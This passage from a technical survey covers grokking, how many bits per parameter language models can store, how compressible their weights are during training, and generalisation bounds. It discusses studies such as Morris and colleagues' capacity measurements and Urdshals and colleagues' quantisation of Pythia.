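The main dataset in "Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners" had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. Two single facts can be combined into a two-step fact. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The training set contained all the single facts and some of the two-step facts, about 7.2 for each single fact. An eight-layer transformer fitted the training set within 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new two-step questions had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. It became almost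 perfect on them after about 50 times as many steps.

The researchers traced the computation by replacing hidden states with those from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the final network, the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity, here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact. The bridge entity influenced the answer very weakly when the network had just fitted its training set, but its influence grew greatly during grokking. Before grokking, the network had probably stored most of the two-step answers directly.

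This allows a rough comparison of how much each solution has to store. The memorising one needs the 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step answers, or 314,000 items. The generalising one needs the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of those it uses in the upper layers, so at most 80,000 items. If φ is the number of two-step answers per single fact, the memorising solution is larger by a factor of at least about

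(1 + φ)/2,

which is 4.1 for φ = 7.2 and 9.5 for φ = 18.

Networks generalised sooner as the ratio φ rose, and with φ = 18 one reached 96.7 per cent on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while φ stayed the same made no such difference, since both solutions then grow in proportion. Wang and colleagues conclude that the decisive factor is the distribution of the data, not a critical dataset size. The efficiency account of Varma and colleagues can accommodate this, because in their task a larger training set adds answers without adding to the rule. Stronger weight decay also made the networks generalise faster, as that account predicts.

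The comparison counts facts in a diagram of the circuit, so it does not measure the complexity of the weights. The network also had enough capacity to memorise the whole list, as in the experiments of Power and colleagues. Storing one of 2,000 possible answers takes about 11 bits, so the 314,000 items need about 3.4 million bits, and a transformer of this shape has roughly 57 million weights in its attention and MLP layers.

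A variant of the experiment gives more direct evidence of compression. The network had to compare two entities on an attribute, such as age. For some entities, the researchers withheld all the values and supplied only comparisons with other entities, about 108,000 in total. The network compared these entities with one another correctly 99.3 per cent of the time. It also gave most of the withheld values when asked for them directly, although it had not been trained to do so. Some 2,000 values can replace all those comparisons, so this result suggests that the network had found the shorter description.

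How a network stores facts also limits where it can apply a rule. In the two-step task, the researchers left 2,000 of the single facts out of all two-step training questions. The network learned these facts but never combined them, even after 2 million training steps. The upper layers store a copy of a fact only if it has served as the second step of a training question, so they lacked copies of these facts. In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both values in parallel and one copy of each fact is enough, so the network also generalised to facts it had seen only singly.

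When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper layers share their parameters, the network began to combine the withheld facts in the two-step task as well, though slowly. This arrangement, which stores each fact only once, generalised furthest in these experiments.

### Whether grokked models are better

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what a model gains from the long training that grokking requires. They used the same kind of dataset and a transformer that shares parameters across its layers. The model fitted the training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to produce the correct bridge entity for the withheld facts, but its final answers became reliable only after about a million steps.

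The researchers avoided the delay by adding two-step training questions that used each withheld fact in both positions, paired with ordinary facts. Within 300,000 steps, the model reached every correct test answer through the bridge entity, as the grokked model did. The two models were also equally good at using new facts later. He and colleagues conclude that this route forms early for facts with enough two-step examples, and that grokking gradually extends it to the remaining facts. A compact solution thus does not need a delay, which agrees with Song and Ye's arithmetic networks that learned the rule straight away.

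A delay does not guarantee a compact solution either. When the added questions used the withheld facts only in the second position, test accuracy again rose late, which looked like grokking. But the model no longer reached its answers through the correct bridge entity. It memorised new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The accuracy curve alone therefore could not show whether the model had learned the rule in the expected form. Because runs often take more than a million steps, He and colleagues tried few ways of adding questions, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

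Models with the proper circuit also had limits. The researchers taught them 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones to prevent forgetting. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a two-step question. When the new fact was the second step, they found the right bridge entity but failed to give the answer. To use new facts in the second step, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts with others.

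## What language models store when data exceed their capacity

The small networks that grok can store all their training examples, but a large language model trains on far more text than its parameters could hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how many bits a model can store, then tracked how much small models stored about their particular training texts as the amount of text grew.

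### Counting stored bits

A model holds information about a text if the text takes fewer bits to write down with the model's help than without it. The amount is

*H*(*x*) − *H*(*x*|model),

where *H*(*x*) is the number of bits that the text *x* takes without the model. Strictly, both terms are Kolmogorov complexities, so Morris and colleagues can only estimate them. For the second they use −log₂ *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives the text.

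Measuring how much a model has stored about a text requires the length of the text's shortest description, which nobody knows for ordinary English. Morris and colleagues therefore began with strings of random tokens, which contain nothing to generalise. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives one of its training strings a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the string takes only 100 bits to encode using the model, so the model has stored the other 604.

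When GPT-style transformers were trained on larger and larger sets of random strings, the number of bits they stored rose with the size of the set and then levelled off at a maximum, the model's capacity. One network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 23.9 million bits. Across models of different sizes, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Most of the bits in a parameter store nothing that this method can detect. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower limits, since a model trained another way might store more in the same parameters.

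### How firm the figure is

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already estimated capacity using facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and turned the facts into short biographies. They count a model's knowledge of *N* people as

*N* log₂(*N*₀/*e*^(*p*₁)) + *N* log₂(*S*₀/*e*^(*p*₂))

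bits. Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of the other facts, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴. The model's average losses on the names and on the other facts, in nats, are *p*₁ and *p*₂. A model that knows everything about a million people has *p*₁ = ln *N* and *p*₂ = 0. It then holds 7.3 bits for each name and 47.6 for the other facts, or about 55 million bits in all.

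When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not noticeably reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. These figures exclude what a model learns about how biographies are worded, which may explain part of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

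Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. Measured capacity rose with training time, from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly. LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter.

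*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. Some sequences were far more common than others. In the longer runs, the 10,000th most common appeared about 420 times and the rarest about 42 times, so too few repetitions may have reduced the amount stored.

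Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, a width of about 19 was enough. At that width, the attention and MLP layers have only 4,617 parameters, so storing all the facts there would take about 150 bits per parameter. No parameter has that many bits, so most of the information must be in the embeddings, which add about 316,000 parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

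| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | about 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers, in small networks | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

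The figure of 3.6 therefore depends on the material, the length of training and which parameters are counted. However, even a factor of seven makes little difference when comparing a language model's capacity with the size of its training text.

### Separating stored text from general knowledge

A model can predict a sentence well because it has stored that sentence or because it knows the language. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues use a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. They define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about its particular training texts beyond this general knowledge. For a text *x*, they estimate it as

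log₂ max(*p*(*x*), *p*_ref(*x*)) − log₂ *p*_ref(*x*),

where *p*_ref(*x*) is the reference model's probability. This is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the text compared with the reference, or zero if it doesn't shorten it.

Take the sentence "Rosa's parrot is called Biscuit", with each word as one token and these invented probabilities:

| | Rosa's | parrot | is | called | Biscuit | Total bits |
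|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of English | 1/2048 | 1/2048 | 1/2048 | 1/2048 | 1/2048 | 55 |
| Reference model | 1/1024 | 1/128 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/512 | 31 |
| Trained model | 1/256 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 13 |

The trained model saves 42 bits compared with a code that treats all 2,048 words alike. General knowledge accounts for 24 of these bits, and the other 18 are unintended memorisation. Eight of the 18 come from the parrot's name, which nobody could guess from knowing English.

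Whether a fact counts as unintended memorisation depends on how well the reference model can predict it. If thousands of web pages mentioned Rosa's parrot, the reference model could probably predict its name too, and the same 8 bits would count as general knowledge.

### When the text outgrows the model

Morris and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of web text, cut into passages of 64 tokens with duplicates removed. Total unintended memorisation rose with the amount of text until the model was full, then fell.

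If a full model only stored as many passages as it could, the amount of detail it held about them would stay at its maximum. The fall suggests that the models replaced some of this detail with patterns the passages share. As with the rule and the table of sums, a shared pattern takes the same number of bits however many passages it helps compress, so it becomes the better use of space once there is enough text.

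However, the fall is partly a result of how memorisation was measured. One reference model was the same size as the trained model and had learned from all the text. A model trained on all the text is practically identical to this reference, so its measured unintended memorisation must be close to zero. The other reference was a larger, better model. Small models trained on a lot of text predict most passages worse than this reference does, and the formula then gives zero even if they remember something.

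A test that needs no reference model gives further evidence of the fall in memorisation. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on very little text could complete every training passage, but those trained on the most text completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones.

Limited capacity may not be the only reason. Basareh and colleagues point out that, with a fixed batch size and number of steps, each example appears less often as the dataset grows. Allen-Zhu and Li's results show that a model stores less when each example appears fewer times.

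### Double descent

A model's loss on unseen text rose as the size of its training text approached its capacity, peaked near the point where the two were equal, and then fell quickly. Morris and colleagues measured both size and capacity in bits, taking the text's size to be its code length under the reference model.

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. In its best-known form, the number of parameters increases while the training set stays the same, and the peak occurs where the model can only just fit the training set. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that a similar peak appears when the model stays the same and the dataset grows.

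Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a model has *d* = 100 weights, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the targets contain noise of variance σ². The model uses the smallest weights that fit the *n* training points or, if no weights fit them all, those with the least squared error. On average, the noise adds

σ²*n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) to the test error when *n* < *d* − 1, and σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when *n* > *d* + 1.

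The error from fitting noise is about σ² with 50 points, 10σ² with 90 and 98σ² with 98. It then falls to 11σ² with 110 points and about σ² with 200. When there are few points, many settings of the weights fit them, and the smallest of these add little error on other inputs. When there are about as many points as weights, very few settings fit, and matching the noise exactly can require very large weights. With many more points, the model can't fit the noise in each one, so most of it averages out.

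Morris and colleagues suggest that a model generalises once it can no longer store texts one by one and has to share information between them. But test loss peaks and drops in the same way in linear regression, which never switches from stored answers to a rule. The drop is therefore consistent with their explanation but only weak evidence for it.

Generalisation in double descent also doesn't always coincide with a shortage of capacity. The final drop in test error comes after the data exceed the model's capacity when the dataset grows, but after the model has more than enough capacity when the model grows instead. Wilson observes that larger models past the peak in this second case fit the training data about as well but can be more compressible, so a preference for simple solutions may help there.

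### Eight billion parameters and several terabytes

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of such a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at about 7 terabytes. The model's capacity is about one two-thousandth of that, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have stored most of its training text word for word.

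A model can still store a great deal of text when its training data exceed its capacity. If a model that knows English well needs 3 bits per token to store a novel, a 100,000-token novel takes 300,000 bits, and 28.8 billion bits would hold about 96,000 such novels. A model can therefore lack room for all its data and still recite well-known books. A later section covers which weights hold such text.

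The same arithmetic shows that general knowledge is compact compared with the text it helps to predict. At 16 bits each, 8 billion parameters contain 128 billion bits. If the model saves just one bit per token compared with a code that doesn't use the patterns of language, it saves 15 trillion bits over the training text, more than 100 times the size of its parameters. Storing individual passages could not save nearly as much, so almost all of the saving must come from knowledge that applies to many texts. But the calculation doesn't show how much space that knowledge takes up, and it might still fill most of the parameters.

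At this scale, a model is far past the point where data equal capacity, which may be one reason double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest another reason, that ordinary regularisation removes the peak in test error.

### Short of room or room to spare

Morris and colleagues originally said that grokking begins when a model's capacity is full. The version published in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word from its abstract. Grokking happens within one long training run, whereas the curves for text compare separate models, each trained on a different amount of data. Those curves could arise without any model first memorising its training set and later generalising.

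The causes also differ. The models trained on the most text could not have stored it all, but Power and colleagues showed with corrupted training sets that small grokking networks have more capacity than they need to memorise their data. In Song and Ye's experiments, grokking at modulus 113 began only when a network could store about two and a half times the list of answers.

The experiments on text are better evidence than grokking about language models, which do run out of capacity. They suggest that a full model uses its capacity for what texts have in common, but they can't show that a model with spare capacity would discard text it had memorised. Grokking is therefore the better evidence that training can favour a rule even when a network has enough capacity to memorise every example, though often with the help of weight decay.

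Varying model size while keeping the task fixed would separate the effect of limited capacity from the effect of more data. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) did this with small transformers on an arithmetic task and a factual one. The smaller models could extend arithmetic to unseen cases but failed to memorise facts, while the larger ones memorised facts but failed to extend the arithmetic. This fits the idea that limited capacity favours learning rules. However, no model trained on both tasks together could extend the arithmetic, even though storing the facts should have left less room for memorising sums.

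### How much room structure saves

Basareh and colleagues tested the claim about storage more directly by comparing random facts with facts that partly follow from one another. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric (if *a* is a sibling of *b*, then *b* is a sibling of *a*), so half the facts were redundant. In another, a third of the facts each followed from two others. From 360 facts upwards, both datasets fitted into narrower transformers than the same number of random facts did.

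This is good evidence that a network can store regular knowledge in fewer parameters, because the researchers looked for the smallest network that worked instead of using a measure such as the norm. The reduction depended on how they trained the networks. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, structured facts needed networks just as wide as random facts did. The shorter description existed in both cases, but the networks learned it only with better settings, including the strength of weight decay. The networks also had to learn every fact in the dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether they could work out facts left out of training.

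Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar saving across different wordings of the same facts. They had a language model write each biography 40 times, which produced 22 gigabytes of text for a million people. The facts in it amount to about 55 million bits, or 7 megabytes. Models trained on such text still stored nearly 2 bits of fact per parameter, so storing 40 versions did not take 40 times the space. These are facts about individuals rather than rules, but storing a fact once and using it in many sentences is also a form of generalisation.

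Tan and colleagues measured what a model stores about its training examples while it improves at a rule it can already partly apply. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions for three passes, and accuracy on new sums rose from 77 per cent to about 95. To find what the adapter had stored about these particular sums, they compared how much it compressed the training answers with how much it compressed unseen ones, correcting for differences in difficulty. The result was about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per sum. The answers come to only about 20,000 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the adapter had room for more than 4 million. It stored almost nothing specific to the training answers despite this spare capacity, though three passes gave it little time to memorise them.

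## How compressible language models are as training proceeds

When small networks grok, their compressed size falls. Language models seem to get harder to compress during pretraining, since the longer they train, the more precisely their weights have to be stored.

### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues measured compressibility in Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable.

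Their main method was quantisation, which rounds parameters to a small set of values so that each needs fewer bits.

1. Choose a limit *m*, and move every weight beyond *m* or −*m* back to that limit.
2. Round each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels between −*m* and *m*.
3. Try different limits and keep the one that gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat with fewer levels until the loss has risen by 0.5.

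A rise of 0.5 in the loss cuts the probability of the right token to about 61% of its previous value. The critical number is the number of levels at which the loss has risen by this amount, and a model with a high critical number is hard to compress.

The critical number rose during training. Over a long stretch of checkpoints, it was nearly linear in the local learning coefficient, which measures how many independent constraints a solution places on the parameters. The linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, but they excluded some checkpoints where the relation was not linear.

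Other kinds of compression mostly gave similar results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, later checkpoints generally needed larger matrices, although the trend flattened out in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Later checkpoints also tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. Removing random attention heads gave results too erratic to compare.

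The straight line supports the underlying theory less than it seems to. For a model with *d* parameters, a learning coefficient λ and an allowed rise in loss of ε, the theory predicts a critical number *n* of levels given by

log₂ *n* ≈ (λ/*d*) log₂(1/ε).

So the logarithm of the number of levels, which is the number of bits per parameter, should be linear in λ. Urdshals and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the number of levels itself. A high R² is not enough to tell which of the two is linear. If the number of levels grew exponentially with λ, as the formula predicts, and doubled over the fitted checkpoints, a straight line through evenly spaced points would still have an R² of 0.99. If it quadrupled, the R² would be 0.97.

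The formula also gives far too few bits. When ε is 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/*d* bits per parameter. The estimates of λ were in the hundreds, which makes λ/*d* less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, but storing a parameter with only two levels takes one bit. The formula applies to very small tolerances and omits constants that must dominate at a tolerance as large as 0.5.

The two measurements may rise together for a reason unrelated to stored information. To estimate λ, the researchers disturbed the weights at random, with a pull of strength 300 towards the starting point, and multiplied the average rise in loss by 30. Suppose the loss rises as ½*hw*² when the weights move a distance *w* in some direction. The random draws of *w* then have a variance of 1/(30*h* + 300), so this direction adds ½*h*/(*h* + 10) to the estimate, which is roughly proportional to *h* when *h* is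 well below 10. The estimate grows when the loss becomes steeper, even though the true λ stays the same. A steeper loss also makes rounding more harmful. Urdshals and colleagues caution that their estimates depend on such settings, and they compare estimates only between checkpoints of the same model.

### Longer training and coarser rounding

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a similar trend in models they trained themselves. The models had between 30 and 220 million parameters and trained on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens. The researchers then rounded the weights with GPTQ, a method that rounds one column of a matrix at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. For a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens and rounded to *P* bits, the loss rose by about

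*C* (*D*^*a*/*N*^*b*) *e*^(−*P*/*c*),

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *C* are fitted constants. Since *a* and *b* were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grew exponentially as the number of bits fell.

For small models trained on a lot of text, the damage from rounding the weights eventually grew faster than training lowered the loss. More text then made the rounded model worse, even though it improved the unrounded one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so disturbing them does more harm.

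Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another cause of the damage from rounding. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage rose early, stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

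In a controlled test, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, then lowered the rate after different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens. Rounding damaged all the final models about equally. The researchers also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again increased with the amount of text. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow at all in the 160-million-parameter model.

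Weight averaging shows even more clearly that two models that predict text about equally well can differ considerably in how much rounding they tolerate. Averaging several recent checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a slightly worse model at full precision than lowering the learning rate did, but a better one after rounding to 3 bits.

A steeper loss is a likely explanation for the rounding damage. As the learning rate fell, the loss became steeper in many directions at once, and its average curvature closely tracked the damage. Pythia's learning rate also fell gradually during training, so part of the trend that Urdshals and colleagues found may have the same cause. Rounding tests measure how precisely a particular set of weights must be stored, which is only an upper limit on how much information the model needs.

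### More knowledge, or more bits for the same knowledge?

Even if language models store more information as they train, this would not contradict the claim that generalising knowledge is stored more compactly. In grokking, the network already answers its training questions correctly, and its complexity falls while those answers stay the same. A language model in pretraining is still learning new words, facts and patterns, so its total stored information can rise even if each regularity takes fewer bits than before.

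The minimum description length principle predicts such a rise, because more data can justify a more complex model. With *n* examples, describing the model takes about λ ln *n* nats, and describing the data takes *n* times the average loss. Suppose a more complex solution raises λ by 1,000 and lowers the loss by 0.05. With 100,000 examples, it adds about 11,500 nats to the description of the model and saves only 5,000 on the data. With a million examples, it adds about 13,800 and saves 50,000.

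Testing the claim would require holding the knowledge fixed. Urdshals and colleagues allowed every checkpoint the same *rise* in loss, so later checkpoints had to stay at a lower loss than earlier ones. A better test would be to compress every checkpoint until it reached the same loss, or until it lost a particular ability, such as making verbs agree with their subjects in phrases that were not in the training text. Before compression, each checkpoint should go through the same learning-rate decay, so that differences in steepness do not distort the result.

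If the claim is right, the bits needed for the ability should fall once the model replaces stored phrases with a rule, even while the model's total rises. Facts that appear in only one document would make a useful control, since no rule can shorten them. None of these studies made this comparison.

### Measuring information without counting parameters

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, estimated the information in a model from its loss curve. Their estimate is the area between the curve and its final value, the same quantity that Yang and colleagues called the regret. If the loss after *D* tokens is a constant plus *BD*^(−β), the area is

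(β/(1 − β)) *BD*^(1−β).

With β = 0.37, a value from earlier work on how loss falls with data, the information grows as *D*^0.63. Ten times as much text then gives the model only 4.3 times as much information, or less than half as much per token. In Pythia checkpoints that had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of model size. That ratio of tokens to parameters is close to compute-optimal, meaning the best balance of model size and data for a given amount of computation.

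This is how total information can rise while the amount per token falls. However, the area is only an estimate, since nobody can reconstruct the model from it. For models the size of Pythia, the area was also larger than the file made by rounding each weight to 4 bits. The curves suggest that it would become smaller than that file only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter description from which the model can be reconstructed. It records how to train a student model on text the student generates itself. A second model, the teacher, trains on real text.

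1. The student generates many possible batches of text from its current predictions.
2. The sender picks one in such a way that the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The message records only the position of the chosen batch in the list.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

The receiver starts with the same untrained student and the same random seed, so it can regenerate each chosen batch and repeat the training without the teacher. Each message takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how far their predictions differ.

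A biased coin shows why this saves space. Suppose the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the student still gives it 0.5. Encoding an actual toss with the student's probabilities takes 1 bit. Choosing among the student's own tosses so that they follow the teacher's odds takes about 0.53 bits per toss in large batches. Once the student has also learned the odds, encoding an actual toss still takes 0.47 bits, while choosing takes almost none. The length of the code therefore reflects what the student learns and not the randomness of the data.

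For compute-optimal language models, the description came to about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the smallest model's final loss, even though the largest had about a hundred times as many parameters. Averaging the predictions of several models shortened the description too. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much information they contain.

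This comparison is close to the one proposed above because it holds performance fixed, but it varies model size instead of training time. It also doesn't separate rules from stored text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have shorter descriptions partly because they learn more from each example and take more computation to decode.

The method could not detect the simplification seen in grokking, because each training step adds to the message and removes nothing. If a model replaced a thousand stored sentences with one rule, the message would still include everything it took to learn the sentences. Qiu and colleagues call this an open problem. They also measure the student, which only approximates the teacher.

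### What the bounds guarantee

The theorem explained earlier limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error if the model has a short description. Lotfi and colleagues used it to obtain the first bounds guaranteeing that a language model does better than guessing on new data. They had to make the models extremely compressible, and did so by restricting how training could change the weights.

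Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that a seed can reproduce. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) gives the trained weights as

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(*Pw*),

where θ₀ holds the initial weights and *w* is a short list of trained numbers. The fixed random matrix *P* expands *w* into the entries of small matrices, whose products are added to the model's weight matrices. The description needs only the seed and the numbers in *w*. With the small matrices alone, and no further restriction to *w*, the bound on how often the model's top choice is wrong was no better than guessing.

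These bounds treat a whole document as one example, because the words within a document are not independent. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so they must be heavily compressed. According to Finzi and colleagues, the compression had to exceed a factor of 100, which left the models writing poor text. The guarantee covers new documents from the same source, but it applies only to these compressed models.

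Later bounds count tokens instead, which gives far more examples. Finzi and colleagues rounded compute-optimal Pythia checkpoints to 4 bits per parameter with GPTQ. The complexity term in their bound is roughly the number of nats of model per training token,

𝒞 ≈ *b* ln 2 × *N*/*D*,

where *b* is the number of bits per parameter. The expected loss is then at most the training loss plus

𝒞 ln *V* + Σ√𝒞 + √(2𝒞) + the loss added by rounding.

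Here *V* is the number of possible tokens, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The term √(2𝒞) comes from mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which limits the loss on any single token.

Finzi and colleagues give a typical example with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats. A model with a training loss of 2 would therefore have an expected loss of at most about 3.8. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 2 per cent, compared with 14 per cent on the training text and 0.002 per cent for uniform guessing.

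The guarantee covers only how well the model would predict each next token in the training text if that token were drawn afresh and its context stayed the same. It doesn't cover new documents or the quality of text that the model writes by itself. It also applies to a rounded version of the model with some guessing mixed into its predictions, not to the original.

Qiu and colleagues used their shorter description in the same kind of bound. For compute-optimal models, the resulting bound was better than one that assumed rounding to 4 bits did no harm, and it improved with model size. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the description grew faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was tightest after about one pass.

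These results, like the capacity estimates in the previous section, make it unlikely that large models rely mainly on stored text. But they do not compare how many bits rules and stored examples take up.

### Hidden states expand, then contract

Measurements of hidden states give different results from measurements of weights. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they fed the model about 10,000 passages and recorded the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each passage. They then calculated how much these vectors varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

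Their first measure, RankMe, is the effective rank defined earlier, calculated from each direction's share of the variance instead of from a matrix's singular values. The second, α-ReQ, measures how quickly the variance drops from one direction to the next. The *i*-th largest variance is roughly proportional to *i*^(−α), so a larger α means that fewer directions account for most of the variance. With 1,000 directions, α = 1 gives a RankMe of about 180 and α = 2 gives about 5.

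While the training loss fell steadily, these measures changed direction twice.

| Phase | RankMe | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Falls quickly | Little yet; its output is repetitive |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Which tokens tend to follow short phrases |
| Compression | Falls | To answer factual questions |

Li and colleagues measured how much the models relied on short phrases by comparing them with a simple predictor, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in the training text and counts what came next there. On a set of trivia questions, 89 per cent of these matches were at most five tokens long. Pythia's probabilities agreed increasingly with the predictor's during the expansion phase. Agreement peaked near the end of that phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on the trivia questions rose mostly during the compression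 phase, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

The order resembles grokking, with something like memorisation followed by a more general skill and a drop in dimension. But matching the statistics of short phrases differs from reciting particular texts, and answering trivia questions depends on stored facts as well as on using a longer context. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. The larger OLMo2 model also showed signs of a further expansion and compression late in pretraining.

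A toy model, a linear network trained to classify inputs with the usual softmax loss, shows that the compression can happen without any switch from memorising to a rule. The common classes separated first and spread out. The rare ones came later and had to reuse the same directions, which concentrated the variance again. This compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when there were as many dimensions as classes. Neither is true of language models, since some tokens are far more common than others and there are many more tokens than dimensions.

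A model with a low effective rank can also rely heavily on directions with little variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent. When they removed those ten and kept all the others, its accuracy was 85 per cent.

Both lines of work include Pythia. Rounding its weights harmed its performance more as training went on, while its hidden states expanded and then contracted. Contracting hidden states are therefore not evidence that the weights have become easier to compress.

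Training after pretraining expanded the hidden states at some stages and contracted them at another. In a model with 8 billion parameters, RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and from human preferences between answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Reinforcement learning also made the model more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256, so its answers became less varied as the hidden states contracted.

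Fine-tuning also shows the difference between activations and weights. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to forecast numerical series, such as measurements over time. When they updated all its weights, the model reached a given accuracy in about one seventh of the steps an untrained network needed. When they made only small, low-rank changes to the attention weights, it took about one fifth of the steps. The change to the weights could therefore be compact, however complex the weights themselves were.

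### Pre-pretraining on logic

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used the measures of Li and colleagues to examine models that learned formal logic before ordinary text. The researchers generated proofs from 247 patterns of inference, such as concluding *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*". They trained a transformer with 254 million parameters to predict the next step in these proofs, using about 2.5 billion tokens. They then replaced the parts tied to the logical symbols and trained the whole network on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

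Before training on text, one model trained on logic, one on bracket-matching languages and one on simple algorithms such as sorting, while a fourth had no preparation. Hidden states in all four expanded and later contracted during training on text, as in the larger models. The model trained on logic contracted the most. It also reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent on 17 language tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared model.

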